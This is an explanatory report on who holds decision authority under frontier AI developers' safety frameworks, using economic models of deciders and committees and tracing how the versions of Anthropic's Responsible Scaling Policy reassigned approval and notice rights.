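# Changes to who decides in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

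## What a safety framework leaves to the people who apply it

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Most frameworks concentrate on a few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do AI research with little human control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published version 1.0 of its framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,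 Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, but the documents serve much the same purpose.

Most of the frameworks centre on conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the developer will add security measures, restrict access and monitor use. The "if" is a threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Those safeguards protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would copy) and limit what users can get the model to do. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks also contain conditions for holding back a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

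Companies made these commitments voluntarily, but the law has begun to require them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state law SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act accept a similar duty under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. There is still little evidence that frameworks work. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply, and no standardised external audits. The company that made a commitment therefore mostly judges for itself whether the commitment's condition has been met.

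### Three decisions about a model

A threshold has no effect until someone determines that a model has reached it, and test results alone rarely settle this capability determination. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could get without it. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the question is whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Evaluators can measure how much further a novice gets through a laboratory protocol with the model than without it, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference is meaningful. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science of evaluation is young. The evidence may also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025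 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Numerical thresholds narrow the judgement at this step, but developers that use them have kept room for judgement elsewhere. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set a trigger at 50% accuracy on a public programming benchmark and kept the option of raising the figure or changing the benchmark. The AI company xAI ties its thresholds to benchmark scores. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) points out that xAI's framework also allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies.

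Once a model has reached a threshold, someone must decide whether its safeguards are sufficient for that level. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires that they be "appropriate". The evidence for this decision concerns how well the safeguards hold when testers attack them, so it differs from the evidence about capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI separated the two for GPT-5. One report covered capabilities and led to the finding that the model had reached the High threshold, and another covered safeguards.

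A company may have to decide on safeguards, and on whether training can continue, long before any release. OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

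The deployment decision is the decision to release a model to the public or to put it into use inside the company. It includes internal use because a model can cause harm even if it is never released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections, and California requires developers to review their risk assessments and mitigations before extensive internal use as well as before release. The deployment decision also involves matters that the other two decisions don't, such as timing, commercial value and who gets access. Microsoft's framework, for instance, calls for a case that the marginal benefits of a model outweigh any remaining risk. The European Commission's chapter makes the same distinction between judging a risk and acting on that judgement. Measure 4.1 covers whether the risks are acceptable, and Measure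 4.2 covers whether to proceed. Developers must find the risks acceptable before they proceed, but that finding doesn't oblige them to proceed.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability determination was the first at that level for any OpenAI model, and it triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. The same day, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full cyber capabilities. A person could fully accept the finding about Astra's abilities and still object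 to that release or to the safeguards around it.

### Two decisions about the framework

People also make decisions about the document itself, including how to interpret it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy requires a comprehensive assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had such an assessment. The policy defines the phrase as a fourfold increase in a measure called effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Someone must still decide whether a particular model meets that definition, and the decision determines whether the comprehensive assessment takes place. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below the standard and did not need the assessment, although the company did run automated tests that ruled out the next level of danger.

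The other is whether to amend the framework. Developers do this often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, two weeks before the announcement about Astra, because the model had come close to the Critical threshold.

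Lawmakers have paid more attention to amendment than to interpretation. The European Commission's chapter requires a framework to describe how the company confirms an update, and California requires it to cover revisiting and updating. Neither lists interpretation as a separate item. For decisions about models, the European text partly describes suitable decision-makers, while the Californian section requires "internal governance practices" without naming a decision-maker.

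### Rights over a decision

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes risk governance as defining "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". A safety framework assigns these roles largely through its choice of verbs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage of Anthropic's policy in which two executives "make the ultimate determination" about a threshold and later "share their decision" with two other bodies. As far as this passage shows, the executives have the right to decide, while the other bodies have only the weaker right to be told.

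We can distinguish six rights over a decision. A person who proposes puts a course of action forward for decision. An adviser gives an opinion that the decider should hear but may ignore. An approver's consent is necessary, so a sole approver in effect makes the decision. A person who can block may stop something that would otherwise go ahead. Blocking differs from approving when the holder stays silent, because a release has to wait for an approver's consent but goes ahead if nobody blocks it. A person with a right to be informed learns of the decision before or after it takes effect. A person who can reverse a decision may undo it after it is made.

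Decision authority means the right to make, approve, block or reverse one of these decisions. It does not include the right to advise or be informed, however senior the person who holds that right.

The right to reverse a decision, or to be informed of it, can lose its value if it takes effect too late. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, as Bengio and colleagues stress, so a board's right to reverse that deployment decision does very little. Similarly, under the European Commission's chapter, the EU's AI Office gets access to an updated framework within five business days after the company confirms it, so the office is informed after the company has made its choice.

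An authority table sets these rights out, with a row for each decision and a column for each right. Blank, it looks like this:

| Decision | Proposes | Advises | Approves | Can block | Receives notice | Can reverse | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | | | | | | | |
| Safeguard decision | | | | | | | |
| Deployment decision | | | | | | | |
| Interpreting the framework | | | | | | | |
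| Amending the framework | | | | | | | |

The last column covers whether people may delegate their rights, what happens if nobody acts, who appoints and dismisses them, and what evidence they see. Two officers with the same right to approve are in very different positions if the executive whose product is under review can dismiss one of them. The European Commission's chapter lists "access to information and knowledge" among the resources that risk managers need, and describes an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk has no responsibility for the research or products that create it.

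### How a revision can shift authority

An authority shift is a revision that changes any entry in the authority table. Readers can find these shifts by filling in one table for the old version and another for the new, then comparing them cell by cell. The shifts take at least eight forms. The examples below are invented.

| What changes | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| The right passes to another person | The chief safety officer approves each release. | The head of product approves each release. |
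| Approval shrinks to consultation or notice | The board approves each release. | The chief executive informs the board of each release. |
| A second approver appears or disappears | The chief executive and the safety officer both approve. | The chief executive approves. |
| An unnamed body replaces a named one | The Model Risk Committee approves the safeguards. | Appropriate leadership approves the safeguards. |
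| The power to delegate widens | The chief scientist decides. | The chief scientist, or any person the chief scientist chooses, decides. |
| The default changes when nobody acts | A release waits until the committee approves it. | A release goes ahead after five days unless the committee objects. |
| The power to appoint or dismiss the decider moves | Only the board may dismiss the safety officer. | The chief executive may dismiss the safety officer. |
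| Access to the evidence changes | The committee receives the full test results. | The committee receives a summary from the development team. |

None of these shifts is bad in itself. Reversing the third example would give the company a new check. A transfer may put a decision with someone who understands it better, and letting changes go ahead by default may suit a minor update that would otherwise wait in a queue. Shifts can also cancel out. If a revision adds a second approver but lets both approvers delegate to the same deputy, one person can still make the decision.

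The definition also leaves out some changes that affect decisions. When a new safety officer takes over, a different person decides, but the office has the same rights, so this does not count as a revision. Nor does it count if a company quietly gives its safety officer a second job running product launches. That second job may matter more than most of the changes in the table, but anyone who compares only the texts will miss it.

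### The screening question

Companies revise their frameworks too often to give every edit a full review. A screening question is a yes-or-no question that someone asks about every proposed revision, and a "yes" sends the revision to fuller review before adoption. The question has to be quick to answer, and a person who had no part in drafting the revision should be able to answer it from the text. A needless "yes" wastes some hours of review, but a mistaken "no" means that the change takes effect without anyone having examined it.

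California's rule on material modifications is close to a screen. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. But this duty applies only after the change, and the section does not define "material". The European Commission's chapter requires companies to reassess a framework when they have grounds to think it has become inadequate. Its examples are changes in how a company develops models, serious incidents and near misses, and changes in the risks. They do not include a change in who decides, though the list is not exhaustive and every update must come with a changelog.

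The obvious screening questions are about the substance of the promise, such as whether the revision raises a threshold, weakens a required safeguard, or drops a category of risk. Suppose a company proposes a revision that does none of these. Its only edit is in an appendix on governance, which now requires the approval of one officer instead of two.

If a framework's thresholds stay the same, whether to question a change in who decides depends on how far two competent people, with the same text and test results, can reach different decisions. It is easy to argue for letting such a change through. The framework binds whoever applies it, so a model that needed stronger safeguards when two officers decided still needs them when one does. Companies also reorganise all the time for reasons unrelated to risk, and asking about every change of title would use up reviewers' time and eventually their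 patience.

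## Formal models: how the decider changes the outcome under a fixed threshold

The case for allowing such a change assumes that the text determines the outcome. Economists have studied when written rules do this and when the outcome depends on who applies them, mostly for companies, loans and juries. Their formal models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of a decision, show which differences between two deciders lead to different decisions, but can't be used to estimate how often a particular officer would release a dangerous AI model.

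### The gap a written rule leaves

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) analyzes contracts that leave some decisions open because specifying what each party must do in every circumstance costs too much. Residual control is the right to make those decisions. For example, if a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and later wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

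Grossman and Hart were mainly explaining who owns which assets, but they apply the same idea to actions. For example, an employer usually has residual control over the details of an employee's job. A safety framework also leaves some details open. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable, so the person who makes the safeguard decision has residual control over that question. If a revision gives the decision to someone else, residual control moves with it, even though the sentence about safeguards stays the same.

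The outcome may still be the same. In Grossman and Hart's main model, the parties can bargain at no cost once they know the circumstances, so they reach the efficient result whoever holds control. A worthwhile second print run goes ahead, and the owner of the press takes a larger share of the gain. But if something obstructs the bargaining, such as transaction costs or one side knowing more than the other, control also affects the total gain.

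Bargaining over an AI release is hard because the people whom a misused model would harm are mostly outside the company and have no practical way to pay it to wait. In the main model, control also affects how much each party invests before any decision arises. By the same logic, an evaluation team that expects an executive to overrule it has less reason to spend months on thorough tests.

None of this implies that the most senior or most cautious person should hold control. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart argues that residual control rights are like any other good in having a best allocation, which sometimes concentrates them and sometimes splits them.

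### Where a decider draws the line

We can make the gap more precise with a simple calculation. Suppose that releasing an AI model brings a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is not, and that withholding it brings nothing either way. If the decider puts the probability of harm at p, the expected value of release is

(1 − p)B − pL

The decider should release when this is above zero, which means when

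p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the decider's cut-off, which depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. A decider who thinks the loss would be 99 times the benefit has a cut-off of 1/100, or 1%. A decider who thinks it would be 19 times the benefit has a cut-off of 1/20, or 5%.

Suppose both deciders accept that an AI model has a 3% chance of causing the harm. If the benefit counts as 1, the first decider expects a net value of 0.97 − 2.97 = −2.00 from a release and blocks it. The second expects 0.97 − 0.57 = +0.40 and goes ahead. Both have read the framework correctly and accept the test results, but they disagree about how bad the harm would be compared with the benefit, and a word such as "sufficiently" doesn't settle that.

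Medicine has long used the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) starts from a classic rule that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. It then adds the patient's values. A patient who gives the harms of treatment twice as much weight as another patient does needs a higher probability of disease before treatment makes sense, so the same test results can justify treating one and not the other.

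Juries are an example closer to a framework's wording, because every juror applies the same standard, reasonable doubt. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) describes four jurors who each receive one clue that is right three times in four. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and if two clues point each way, the probability of guilt remains 50%. Two jurors convict above 40% and the other two only above 60%, so they disagree even after sharing all their clues.

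Deciders with the same moral views can have different cut-offs. Someone who counts only the part of the loss that falls on the company will have a higher cut-off. If that part is a fifth, a ratio of 99 shrinks to about 20 and the cut-off rises from 1% to 4.8%. Personal gain also raises the cut-off. In *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014), one party gets an extra private benefit when a good project goes ahead, and so accepts projects on weaker evidence. In the example above, a private benefit of about 4.2 times B would raise a 1% cut-off to 5%.

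A framework could fix the cut-off by stating a maximum probability of harm. That would remove the disagreement about values, but two people could still estimate the probability differently from the same tests. If two deciders agree on the probability but use different cut-offs, the choice between them matters only when the probability falls between those cut-offs. With cut-offs of 1% and 5%, for example, both would release an AI model at 0.5% and block one at 20%.

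### How many people must agree

In the models so far, one person decides alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, model several people reviewing the same project. Reviewers sometimes reject good projects or accept bad ones, and the structure of the organisation determines how these errors combine. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project, while in what they call a polyarchy, any one reviewer can accept it.

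Suppose two reviewers each wrongly pass an unsafe AI model 20% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If both must approve, an unsafe model gets through only when both are wrong, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They block a safe model when at least one of them is wrong, or 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time. If one approval is enough, an unsafe model gets through 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, and the reviewers block a safe one 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

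Changing "and" to "or" in a list of approvers therefore makes the release of an unsafe AI model nine times as likely, even though the reviewers' skill and the thresholds stay the same. But this only holds if the second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. The table shows what happens as their errors become correlated, from 0, where the errors are independent, to 1, where both reviewers are always wrong about the same AI models.

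| Rule | Correlation of errors | Unsafe model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | n/a | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Both must approve | 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both must approve | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Either may approve | 0 | 36% | 1% |
| Either may approve | 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% |
| Either may approve | 1 | 20% | 10% |

At full correlation the second reviewer is a copy of the first, and both rules give the same result as a single reviewer. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove this for committees of any fixed size and any number of required approvals. They also measured correlations among 28 language models that reviewed items with known answers, such as computer programs that either worked or didn't. Repeated runs of a single language model had a median correlation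 of 1.00, so a majority vote among three runs barely helped. Openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. (Li and Hai measure the correlation of underlying judgements, so their figures aren't on the same scale as the table.)

These results are about language models, and executives may differ from one another more or less than models do. Still, two officers who read the same report from the same evaluation team share an obvious source of error. A revision could replace an outside approver with a second insider and still require two signatures. If that raised the correlation between the two approvers' errors from 0 to 0.5, unsafe releases would triple, from 4% to 12%.

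Requiring more approvals isn't always better, because it also blocks more safe models. With the independent reviewers above and a loss 99 times the benefit, two approvals beat one once about 0.6% of the AI models up for release are unsafe. If the loss is only 19 times the benefit, the share must reach about 2.9%. Li and Hai prove more generally that as the loss from wrongly accepting a bad case grows, the best number of required approvals rises or stays the same. Reviews also take time and money, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988) account for this in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* when they work out the best committee size and how much agreement to require.

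Wider powers to delegate can also create the "either may approve" problem. If five deputies can each approve a release, and a team can ask one after another until somebody agrees, an unsafe AI model gets approved 67% of the time at the same error rates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even if everyone who can act alone cares only about the common good, somebody will act more often than is best.

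Garfagnini and colleagues point out that Sah and Stiglitz's original model doesn't account for how reviewers change their behaviour when the structure changes. A reviewer whose approval takes effect only if a colleague also approves has less reason to be careful. If requiring a second signature led each reviewer to pass 45% of unsafe AI models instead of 20%, the pair would let through about 20%, as many as one careful reviewer working alone. Later researchers have tested the original predictions on real organisations, including mutual funds, as *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes.

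### Formal and real authority

The person a framework names as the decider may not be the one who determines the outcome in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects without knowing at first what each would bring. Each puts in effort to find out, and may fail. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she fails and he succeeds, she approves his proposal, because a choice of her own could easily turn out worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps the formal right to decide.

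Superiors who are overloaded or must decide in a hurry are often in this position. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report, too late to do much except accept it. A committee that first sees an AI model's test results just before launch is in a similar position.

The model also shows how much the superior loses by handing over the formal right. Let E be the probability that she becomes informed and e the probability that he does. Let α be the share of her best possible payoff that she receives when his favourite project goes ahead, so that α = 1 means she is just as happy with his choice as with her own. If we hold everyone's effort fixed and subtract her payoff without the right from her payoff with it, what remains is this share of her best payoff:

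E × e × (1 − α)

If she is informed half the time, he is informed 80% of the time and α is 0.7, she loses 12% of that payoff by giving him the right to decide. If she is informed only 10% of the time, she loses 2.4%, because she was already approving most of what he proposed.

In practice, how much people investigate depends on who decides. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, and his superior has less. If their preferences differ enough, a subordinate may also withhold information that his superior could use against his project. A revision that moves approval from an executive to a sceptical board could therefore leave the board less well informed than the executive was.

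An uninformed approver can still have leverage. In the basic model, the superior prefers the subordinate's project to no project. Aghion and Tirole note that this changes if some proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing. She can then refuse everything until he gives her evidence she can verify that rules those proposals out. Someone who approves AI releases is usually in this stronger position, because an unsafe release is worse than no release. But she loses this leverage if releases go ahead by default when nobody objects by a deadline, because the team behind a release can say nothing and wait.

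### Would insiders with the same incentives decide alike?

If two insiders have the same incentives and the same information, moving authority from one to the other changes nothing, because they estimate the same probability of harm and apply the same cut-off. If their errors are also identical, it doesn't matter whether one or both must sign. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if each side is fully content with the other's favourite project, payoffs and each side's effort are the same whoever holds the formal right to decide.

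Some of the formal models support the objection even when incentives differ. Garfagnini and colleagues consider an uninformed boss and an informed adviser who leans toward acceptance. Suppose half of all AI models are safe, and releasing an unsafe one does three times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The adviser sees a signal between 0 and 1, with higher values more reassuring. (These values are illustrative, and the signal has the linear form that the paper uses for tractability.) If the boss could see the signal, she would release above 0.75. An adviser with a private gain equal to the ordinary benefit recommends release above 0.6. The boss follows his advice anyway, because on average the AI models he recommends are worth releasing. Giving him the decision outright therefore makes no difference, and 16% of unsafe AI models are released either way, compared with about 6%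 under her own cut-off. The adviser already had real authority, so a screening question about formal transfers would have come too late to catch the problem.

Deimen and Szalay reach a similar result in a model of two divisions of a company, where the informed division gets its way no matter who holds formal authority.

The result changes if the adviser's private gain is three times the ordinary benefit. He would then recommend release for any signal above 0.43, and the boss, who knows this, ignores him and releases nothing. If a revision makes him the decider, about 33% of unsafe AI models get through, along with 82% of safe ones. The transfer now matters a great deal. (It isn't all bad, since the boss had been blocking every safe model too.)

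Authority also matters when the boss has information of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues find that she then does better by hearing a recommendation and keeping the decision than by handing it over or requiring both to vote yes. By contrast, Dessein finds in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a superior prefers to delegate to someone better informed, as long as their interests don't conflict too much, and that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The results differ partly because Dessein's decider picks from a continuous range, where a biased adviser's vagueness loses a lot of useful detail, while Garfagnini and colleagues' decider can only accept or reject. An AI release has elements of both, because a company decides whether to release at all and also how much access to give to whom.

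For committees, the objection's best support is Gerardi and Yariv's *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, which shows that if jurors can talk freely before voting, every rule short of unanimity can produce the same set of outcomes. The jurors settle on a verdict in discussion and then all vote for it, so no single vote can change the result. On a committee of five that talks freely, it may matter little whether a release needs three votes or four.

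But requiring all five members to agree gives each one a veto, and the equivalence no longer holds. The result also doesn't apply to the appendix that now requires one officer's approval instead of two, because it requires at least three voters. With two approvers, the only possible rules are that both must agree or that either may decide.

A veto can also make discussion less honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that a unanimity rule can lead members to share all their information only when they all know they want exactly the same things. Adding or removing a veto can therefore affect what members tell one another as well as how they vote.

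These models leave out much of what happens in a company. They mostly take each person's preferences as given, although an officer's willingness to say no surely depends on who can fire that officer. Most cover a single decision, whereas real officers make a series of decisions under deadlines and build reputations. The models also assume the decider can estimate the probability of harm reasonably well, but for a new AI model the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured the error rates, correlations or private gains of the people who make these decisions at AI developers, so the percentages above show the direction of an effect but not its size.

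The objection also depends on facts that a framework doesn't contain. The head of safety and the head of product may both own shares in the company, but if only one of them is responsible for the launch date, their incentives differ. A reviewer can compare the two texts and see that a decision has moved from one person to the other, but to find out whether both would have decided the same way, the reviewer has to know how the company pays them, whom they report to and what evidence each of them sees.

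## Anthropic: who decides under each version of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The most important parties in the authority tables for Anthropic's policy are the chief executive (CEO), the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The RSO is the executive who carries out the policy. The board oversees the CEO and the RSO, and the LTBT, a body separate from Anthropic's investors, elects a majority of the board.

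### The board stops approving tests

Under version 1.0, the board approved the company's capability tests in advance, so the directors helped decide what would count as evidence of danger. Version 2.0 ended this in October 2024 and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, without a fixed list of tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains in its changelog that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests change too often for a board to approve them all.

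That is a reasonable argument, but the revision moved a choice from the directors to the staff who prepare the case and the executives who approve it. It also changed several thresholds, so we can learn little from it about the effect of changing who decides alone.

Whether a change needs formal approval can depend on who interprets the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that, in the policy's first year, staff replaced the placeholder tasks that version 1.0 had specified for testing autonomy. The company thought the new tests were better, but acknowledged that the old policy could also be read as requiring an amendment first.

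### The 2.x rule

The decision rules in version 2.2 appear to hold for all the 2.x versions, since the changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 concern thresholds and security standards. Staff compile a Capability Report containing the test results, an argument that the model is far enough from the thresholds, and a recommendation on what to do. The CEO and the RSO then "make the ultimate determination" and "decide any deployment-related issues". If they decide to deploy, they share their decision and the report with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". When a model needs stronger safeguards, a Safeguards Report goes through the same steps.

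| Decision (2.x) | Proposes | Advises | Approves | Receives notice | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | Authors of the Capability Report | Internal and external experts | CEO and RSO | Board and LTBT | Notice comes before deployment |
| Safeguard decision | Authors of the Safeguards Report | Internal and external experts | CEO and RSO | Board and LTBT | Notice comes before deployment; approval lapses without annual renewal |
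| Deployment decision | Authors of both reports | Internal and external experts | CEO and RSO | Board and LTBT | Notice comes before deployment |
| Interpreting the policy | Not stated | Not stated | RSO; for unintended ambiguities, RSO or CEO | Not stated | The next update should clear up the ambiguity |
| Amending the policy | CEO and RSO | LTBT | Board | Public | Notice comes before the change takes effect |

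The table has no columns for blocking or reversing a decision because the policy gives nobody the right to do either. But a board can normally instruct or dismiss a chief executive. The words "before moving forward" matter to directors because hearing about a release beforehand gives them time to step in.

The requirement for two executives is a weaker check than it looks. Version 2.2 describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" but doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses them, or what happens if they disagree with the CEO. An officer who works under the CEO and reads the same report is unlikely to provide the independent judgement that makes a second approver useful. For unintended ambiguities in the policy, the company can act on the judgement of just one of them, the RSO "or" the CEO.

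The RSO can also take some extra precautions without anyone else's agreement. The RSO can order a comprehensive assessment of a model that falls below the "notably more capable" standard, and can limit further training when a model is just under a threshold.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the revision also aimed to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

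*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another of the company's reasons. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Version 3.0 made the consequences of a declaration less severe but left the same two executives in charge.

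Staff now write one Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. The CEO and RSO still "make the ultimate determination", but that determination now covers the adequacy of the risk assessment and any resulting plans for development or deployment. They inform the board and the LTBT of the decision "following approval" of the report.

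Anthropic could still hold a release until the directors have read the report, but the policy no longer requires it to. Not every release comes with a Risk Report, and if Anthropic releases a model between reports, the board may get no notice under the policy until the next one. Only the RSO, whose duties include approving deployment decisions, has a clear role in such a release, although the CEO and RSO may have approved the plan in an earlier report. When Anthropic puts a risky model into internal use between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

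Version 3.0 also makes it less clear who decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Version 2.2 assigned that decision to the CEO and RSO. In version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research when "we determine" that it has. A Risk Report must discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold, so the two executives approve that conclusion when they approve the report, but the policy does not specify who makes the determination outside a report.

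The default when the evidence is unclear also changed. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. Under version 3.0, the threshold for automated research takes effect only once the company decides that a model has met it. So if two executives couldn't decide whether a model had reached that threshold, version 2.2 would have required stronger safeguards, but version 3.0 would not.

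| Decision (3.0) | Proposes | Advises | Approves | Receives notice | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Separate internal reviewers; usually outside experts | CEO and RSO, through the report | Board and LTBT | Notice follows approval; no named decider outside a report |
| Safeguard decision | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Separate internal reviewers; usually outside experts | CEO and RSO, through the report | Board and LTBT | Notice follows approval |
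| Deployment decision | Not stated | Separate internal reviewers; usually outside experts | CEO and RSO; in some cases the board and LTBT too | Board and LTBT | Between reports, the text names only the RSO |
| Interpreting the policy | Not stated | Not stated | RSO | Not stated | None |
| Amending the policy | CEO and RSO | LTBT | Board | Public | Notice comes on or before the effective date |

### When the board and the LTBT must approve

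Version 3.0 also gave the board and the LTBT a right to approve some decisions about models, which they did not have under the 2.x rules. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose much the same risk. For example, if three rivals already sell models that give dangerous help with biology, Anthropic could argue that a fourth makes little difference, even though it would be dangerous if it were the only one.

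The policy requires board and LTBT approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. If the company finds that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk, it must add material to the report, such as a comparison with competitors. Williams and Freund describe board and LTBT approval as necessary at this lower threshold too, which the text doesn't require. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, goes further and describes the policy as giving the board and the LTBT vetoes over big advances in capabilities. A big advance alone doesn't give either body a veto, because the CEO and RSO can approve a very capable model themselves if they argue that it is safe in absolute terms.

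The policy doesn't say who decides whether an argument played a major role. The RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the question probably falls to the RSO, one of the two officers who would lose their sole control over the decision if the answer were yes. The directors and trustees can read the report and object to the answer, but only after the officers have approved it.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, suggest that Anthropic could use a simpler trigger and require board sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would add little burden and make the company more accountable. The trigger wouldn't depend on how the executives choose to argue for a release, but someone would still have to decide whether a model is above the level. If the same two executives decide, they could avoid the board by finding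 that the model falls just short.

Readers have to compare the texts by hand to find these changes. Anthropic's policy page offers a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for a summary, but doesn't mention that the board is now notified after approval.

### Four smaller revisions in 2026

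Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets readers distinguish changes to thresholds from changes to who decides.

| Version | Threshold | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Clearer definition for automated AI research | Probably the end of the "separate" internal reviewers |
| 3.2, April 29 | No change | LTBT may request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
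| 3.3, May 26 | New definition for novel chemical and biological weapons | No change listed |
| 3.4, July 8 | New definition for automated AI research | Fewer employees see the full Risk Report |

Version 3.2 is the clearest example of authority shifting without a change in thresholds. Under version 3.0, Anthropic chose its outside reviewers "in consultation with" the board and the LTBT. It must now "obtain the approval of the LTBT", but still only has to consult the board. The LTBT can also request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must then arrange. The LTBT now gets regular briefings on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analysis, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic promised it little beyond the finished reports and the safety roadmap.

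This revision strengthened oversight by granting three rights, but it left every threshold and safeguard unchanged. A reviewer who checked only thresholds and safeguards would have approved it, and would also approve a revision that took those rights away.

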